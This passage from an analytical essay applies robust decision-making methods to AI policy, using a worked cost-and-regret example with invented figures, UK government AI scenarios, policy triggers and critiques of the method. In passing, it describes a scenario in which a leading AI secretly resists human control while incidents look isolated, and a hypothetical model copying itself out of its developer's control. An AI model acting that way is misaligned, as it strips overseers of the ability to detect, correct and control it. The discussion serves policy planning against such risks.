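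RAND's study of terrorism insurance shows how step 3 can narrow a dispute. The analysts varied 17 factors over thousands of runs and found that two largely determined whether the programme saved taxpayers money: how much Congress would pay uninsured owners after a large attack, and the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice the losses of 11 September 2001. The other 15 factors made little difference, so people did not need to agree on them to judge whether the programme saved money.

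Risk Management Solutions, a firm that advises insurers, had estimated the chance of an attack. The analysts used its estimates and asked how wrong they would have to be to reverse the conclusion. Officials could treat a disputed AI forecast in the same way.

### A worked example with two futures

Suppose some ministers have to choose a policy for a new kind of AI that will turn out to be either harmless or dangerous. They disagree about which is more likely but agree on what each policy would cost in each future, including both the burden of any rule and any damage from the AI. They can have no rule, require licences now, or make companies report their test results and require licences if a result is bad enough. All figures are invented and in billions of dollars.

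| Policy | Cost if AI is harmless | Cost if AI is dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| Licensing now | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Reporting duties with a trigger | 4 | 45 | 15 |

Reporting isn't the best policy in either future. If AI is harmless, having no rule is cheaper, and if AI is dangerous, licensing now is cheaper because it prevents damage that would otherwise happen before the trigger. But reporting is never very expensive. If p is the chance that AI is dangerous, the expected costs are:

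- No rule: 100p
- Licensing now: 20 + 10p
- Reporting with a trigger: 4 + 41p

Reporting has a lower expected cost than no rule when p is above 4/59 (about 7%), and a lower expected cost than licensing when p is below 16/31 (about 52%). So a minister who puts the danger at 10% and one who puts it at 50% should both choose reporting, although the first expects it to cost $8.1 billion and the second $24.5 billion. Even a minister who puts the danger at 5%, and so prefers no rule, would expect to lose only about $1 billion by accepting reporting.

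A minister who refuses to give any probability can instead compare policies by regret, which is how much more a policy costs than the best policy for the future that occurs. If AI is dangerous, the best policy is licensing at $30 billion, so having no rule has a regret of $70 billion and reporting has one of $15 billion. If AI is harmless, licensing has a regret of $20 billion and reporting has one of $4 billion. Reporting therefore has the smallest maximum regret.

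The ministers can agree on a policy without agreeing on the probability only because they already agree on the costs. If reporting duties cost $10 billion more in both futures than the ministers thought, reporting wouldn't be the cheapest policy at any probability. A government may therefore have to settle any dispute over costs before it can choose a policy this way.

### The UK government's scenarios

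The UK government has written its own scenarios without a computer model. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible worlds in 2030 for departments to test their policies against. The office deliberately doesn't estimate how likely each one is. It also assumes that the UK government takes no action, so that officials can add their own policy and work out what would change.

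The office scored each future from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, three of which appear below. A high security score means that AI stays under control and misuse is limited.

| Scenario | AI capability | Security | Job displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | 5 |

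The futures can expose weaknesses in a policy that officials would miss if they considered only whether progress will be fast or slow. In Open Frontier, progress slows, but models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best ones, and criminals use them widely. A licensing law for the largest developers would miss much of that danger, and a trigger tied to the most advanced models might never go off. In Take-Off, the leading AI system secretly resists human control, and the incidents that come to light look isolated, so a trigger based on reported incidents would probably fail too.

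Five futures are too few to show exactly why a policy fails. Take-Off, the future with the most capable AI, also has the worst security and almost the most concentrated industry, and none of the five combines very capable AI with good security. If a policy fails in Take-Off, an official can't tell whether fast progress or poor security caused the failure. Several hundred model runs could separate the two causes, but only if someone had a good enough model of AI.

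The office also made judgements about likelihood when it chose its futures. For the first set, in 2023, it took five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. It cut these to 13 by removing those that seemed incoherent or implausible, and calling a future implausible is a rough way of giving it a low probability. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

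Scenarios go out of date as well. The office had to rewrite the 2023 set because AI, investment and world politics had changed. The lower end of the new set may already underestimate AI's capabilities. A capability score of 1 means that AI in 2030 supports scientific discoveries but can't drive breakthroughs by itself. Three months after the office published that description, AI agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics.

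### Sorting policies by timeline

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. They think governments should build technical expertise, test AI systems, track capabilities and set up forums for international coordination whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if it arrives soon, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense mainly if it arrives later.

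They also recommend different evidence for timing different policies:

| Policy area | What should determine the timing |
|---|---|
| Safety and security | What AI systems have shown they can do, even before companies sell them |
| Research, infrastructure and talent | No trigger, because stopping and restarting is expensive |
| Jobs and retraining | Observed effects on employment, wages and productivity |

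Officials who wait for evidence on jobs still need to start work early, because passing laws and setting up systems to pay benefits can take years. Sarma and colleagues add that sudden, widespread automation could overwhelm retraining schemes.

They take seriously the harm that preparing too early can do. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over new ones and discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never tried to make. They therefore reject the argument that, because being unprepared would be worse, governments should plan for the earliest date. That argument could justify almost any amount of spending on precautions.

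### What makes a trigger work

A trigger is an observable event or measurement, fixed in advance, that sets off a review or a prepared response. Sarma and colleagues suggest two for AI: AI systems independently completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume slow progress.

Officials would have to define both triggers more precisely. An AI system that completes half of its projects is much less useful than one that completes nearly all of them, so the software trigger should specify a success rate. The research trigger needs someone to measure it. AI companies have the best information, but Sarma and colleagues expect them to be reluctant to share it, partly because of what regulators might do. A trigger that relies on figures from the companies it would restrict needs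 an independent check.

It also has to leave enough time to respond. The Government Office for Science cites METR's estimates of the length of software tasks that AI can complete about half the time. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. At that pace, it would reach two 40-hour weeks in autumn 2026.

Suppose AI becomes dangerous once it can do a month of skilled work, or about 160 hours, and a government needs a year to prepare. The length of tasks AI can do would grow sixteenfold in that year, so the government would have to set its trigger at 10 hours. By METR's estimate, AI had already passed 10 hours in February 2026. The Californian water agency could check its trigger every five years, but for AI even a yearly check could come too late.

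A government can shorten the delay by preparing the response in advance, including the legal powers, staff and money. It can also agree beforehand on the standard for acting, which American officials hadn't done when they restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) explains why organisations often fail to maintain good triggers. False alarms make triggers less credible and create pressure to relax them, while missed warnings let harm build up. Without steady funding, monitoring declines into occasional checks that give no early warning. Managers also resist written triggers because they want to stay free to respond to competitors.

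The three-policy example can show how much a trigger's reliability matters. Assume that if the trigger fails, a dangerous AI does the full $100 billion of damage on top of the $4 billion cost of reporting:

| Chance that the trigger works when AI is dangerous | Reporting is the cheapest policy if the chance of danger is |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7% to 52% |
| 80% | 8% to 37% |
| 50% | 14% to 26% |
| Below about 31% | Never |

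If the trigger works 80% of the time, the minister who puts the danger at 50% should go back to supporting immediate licensing. The ministers can agree on the trigger while disagreeing about the danger, but only if they both think the trigger is likely to work. False alarms would further narrow the range of danger estimates at which the trigger is the best policy, because they would impose licensing on harmless AI.

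### What should happen when a trigger goes off

Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were supposed to stay difficult for years, and policy didn't change dramatically after any of these. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, people dispute its meaning when AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Sarma and colleagues therefore want triggers to prompt a reassessment.

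A reassessment can reopen the original argument. A minister who accepted the trigger because she thought it would never be met may decide, when it is, that the test was a poor one. One compromise would be a short automatic measure, such as a 60-day delay to new releases, with a review during that time. Because the delay would already be in force, opponents of action would gain less by dragging out the review.

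Organizations also have to coordinate their responses. AI companies' safety policies set conditions for adding safeguards or holding back a model, but Mengesha argues that each policy covers only one company and particular kinds of hazard. It isn't clear what other companies, cloud providers or governments would do if, for example, a model copied itself out of its developer's control but failed to improve itself further. Mengesha also cites experiments with climate games, in which players contributed much less to preventing a disaster when they didn't know exactly how much was needed.

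Mengesha proposes a public registry of plans for such scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each state in advance what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. They could do this without agreeing on how likely a scenario is. A company that failed to act when the conditions it had stated were met might lose a bond it had paid beforehand.

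A registry could make coordination easier, but companies could file impressive plans they have no ability or intention to carry out. Regular exercises would expose some of those plans. Mengesha thinks a basic registry would need only a set of scenarios, willing participants, regular exercises and a body to review the plans. It wouldn't need a worldwide agreement, which seems unlikely soon.

### Whether probabilities come back in

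*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) questions whether robust decision making really avoids using probabilities. Analysts who call a policy robust because it succeeds in more futures than the alternatives need a way of counting futures. If the 200 futures in the water study count equally, saying that a plan fails in 120 of them is much like giving it a 60% chance of failure. Adding more dry futures would have made the plan look worse, even if conditions in California had not changed.

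Analysts could try to avoid this by testing a policy against many probabilities, but the same problem returns. If an official won't choose between a 10% and a 50% forecast of danger and gives each an equal chance of being right, she has in effect adopted a forecast of 30%. Mogensen and Thorstad trace this argument to the statistician Leonard Savage.

They consider the reply that the evidence may be too thin for any probability to be correct. If so, there is no right forecast for the official to find, and weighting the forecasts doesn't mean saying how likely each is to be right. They doubt that this reply works for possible futures, because exactly one future will happen. They also note that researchers in this field often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct probability to know.

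The objection is strong against claims that a policy works in "most" futures. It is weaker against the three-policy example, where each minister checks whether her own probability falls between 7% and 52%. But somebody still has to decide which futures to include. If the ministers had left out the dangerous one, they would all have chosen to have no rule.

Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early RAND study of climate policy that used 1,611 combinations of assumptions to represent a much larger set. As a last step in such a study, analysts search the combinations they left out for any that would overturn the recommendation, which partly guards against a bad selection of futures. For AI, a government could pay critics of a policy to do this search.

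### Which rule to choose by

People who accept the same futures and costs may still choose different policies, because there are several ways to define robustness:

| Rule | Choice in the three-policy example |
|---|---|
| Lowest cost in the worst future | Licensing now, at $30 billion |
| Smallest maximum regret | Reporting, at $15 billion |
| Cheapest over the widest range of probabilities | Licensing now, narrowly (48 percentage points, against 45 for reporting) |
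| Cost of no more than $50 billion in either future | Licensing now or reporting |

Regret also depends on which policies are available. Suppose officials could ban the AI, at a cost of $60 billion if it is harmless and $5 billion if it is dangerous. The ban has a maximum regret of $60 billion, so nobody using this rule would choose it. But it lowers the best possible cost in the dangerous future from $30 billion to $5 billion. That raises the maximum regret from reporting to $40 billion and from licensing to $25 billion, so licensing is now the better choice. An opponent of reporting could therefore get it rejected by proposing a ban that she doesn't want.

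Mogensen and Thorstad think this is a good reason to use a fixed threshold, such as the $50 billion limit, which doesn't change when someone adds an option. They give another reason that applies especially to catastrophes. If the Earth became uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, the regret would be zero despite the catastrophe, because no policy would have done better.

A threshold can also let through needlessly bad policies. Reporting duties with a pointless extra form that costs $1 billion would still fall under the $50 billion threshold. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest using the threshold only to rule policies out, then choosing among the rest on other grounds. They think the approach's supporters still need to explain why "good enough in many futures" is the right standard, though they don't conclude that the approach is mistaken. For officials, the practical lesson is to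 agree on the rule before anyone sees which policy it favours.

### Distrusted models and weak policies

Running a model many times with different inputs shows how much those inputs matter, but it gives an official who distrusts the model no reason to trust it more, because every run has the same structure. If the water model had left out an important part of the region's supply, all 200 of its futures could have been wrong for the same reason.

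Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends using several kinds of model and involving the parties to a decision in the analysis. Using several kinds of model should help when they make different mistakes, but their agreement will be misleading if they all leave out the same danger. Involving the parties may make them more willing to accept the results, since they can put in their own assumptions.

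A very simple model can be easier to trust. The three-policy example contains six costs, and anyone who disputes one can change it and see how the result changes. The example leaves out a great deal, but an official can list the omissions, which is hard with a model that has dozens of inputs.

Robust policies may also be weak. Most of the measures that Sarma and colleagues recommend regardless of the timeline help a government understand a danger but don't reduce it. People may agree on these measures partly because they don't commit anyone to anything difficult. And a trigger gives no protection against a danger that arrives without warning. If the AI in the example did all its damage before anyone saw a bad test result, reporting would be worse than no rule, because the government would suffer the same loss and also pay for the reports.

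A trigger would be stronger if the law included the later measure, licensing, from the start. The minister who puts the danger at 10% has some reason to accept this if the trigger rarely gives false alarms, because she thinks there is a 90% chance that AI is harmless and licensing never starts. If she will accept reporting but not licensing after a bad result, she hasn't accepted the policy in the table, and its $45 billion figure is too low.

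Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that much of the preparation they recommend could come too late if AI matches people at most valuable work within one to four years, as some company leaders expect. They see this as a reason to start now with what governments can do quickly. An official who thinks a dangerous system could arrive before a working trigger is in place also has a reason to prefer licensing now to reporting.

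### Evidence that the method improves decisions

There is little direct evidence that robust decision making leads to better results. Both cases are RAND's accounts of its own work. The water agency changed its plan and Congress renewed the insurance programme, but nobody can observe what they would have done without the analysis. The analysts calculated the fall from 120 high-cost futures to 25 with the same model they used to improve the plan, so it isn't an independent test.

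Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the method is too new to have a suitable track record on decisions whose effects take decades to appear. They accept that there is plenty of evidence of traditional methods failing under deep uncertainty, but this evidence doesn't show that this alternative works better than the others.

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, compared scenarios with forecasts by asking people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, and noted how little research had tested the effects of either. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, used experiments and interviews with decision-makers to study the kind of scenarios analysts find in step 3. Lempert, a leading developer of the method, co-wrote both studies. Studies like these can show how people respond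 to information, but not whether a government's policy turns out better ten years later.

The method has also been hard to put into use. *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues) catalogues 28 resources and 16 tools for methods of this kind, but reports that practical use remains limited. *Decision making under deep uncertainties* (Bonjean Stanton and Roelich, 2021) notes the criticism that these methods don't fully reflect the circumstances in which people make decisions. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* reports that even well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy if they contain irrelevant information or lack support within the organisations that should use them. Much the same obstacles keep officials from using forecasts.

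The UK's 2023 scenarios would be a good way to test whether planning for several futures improves policy. The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used them widely, which is evidence of demand but not of better policies. The office could randomly assign some policy teams to test their plans against all five futures and others to plan around a single best estimate. After two or three years, independent reviewers could compare how often each group had needed emergency changes and how much its precautions had cost.
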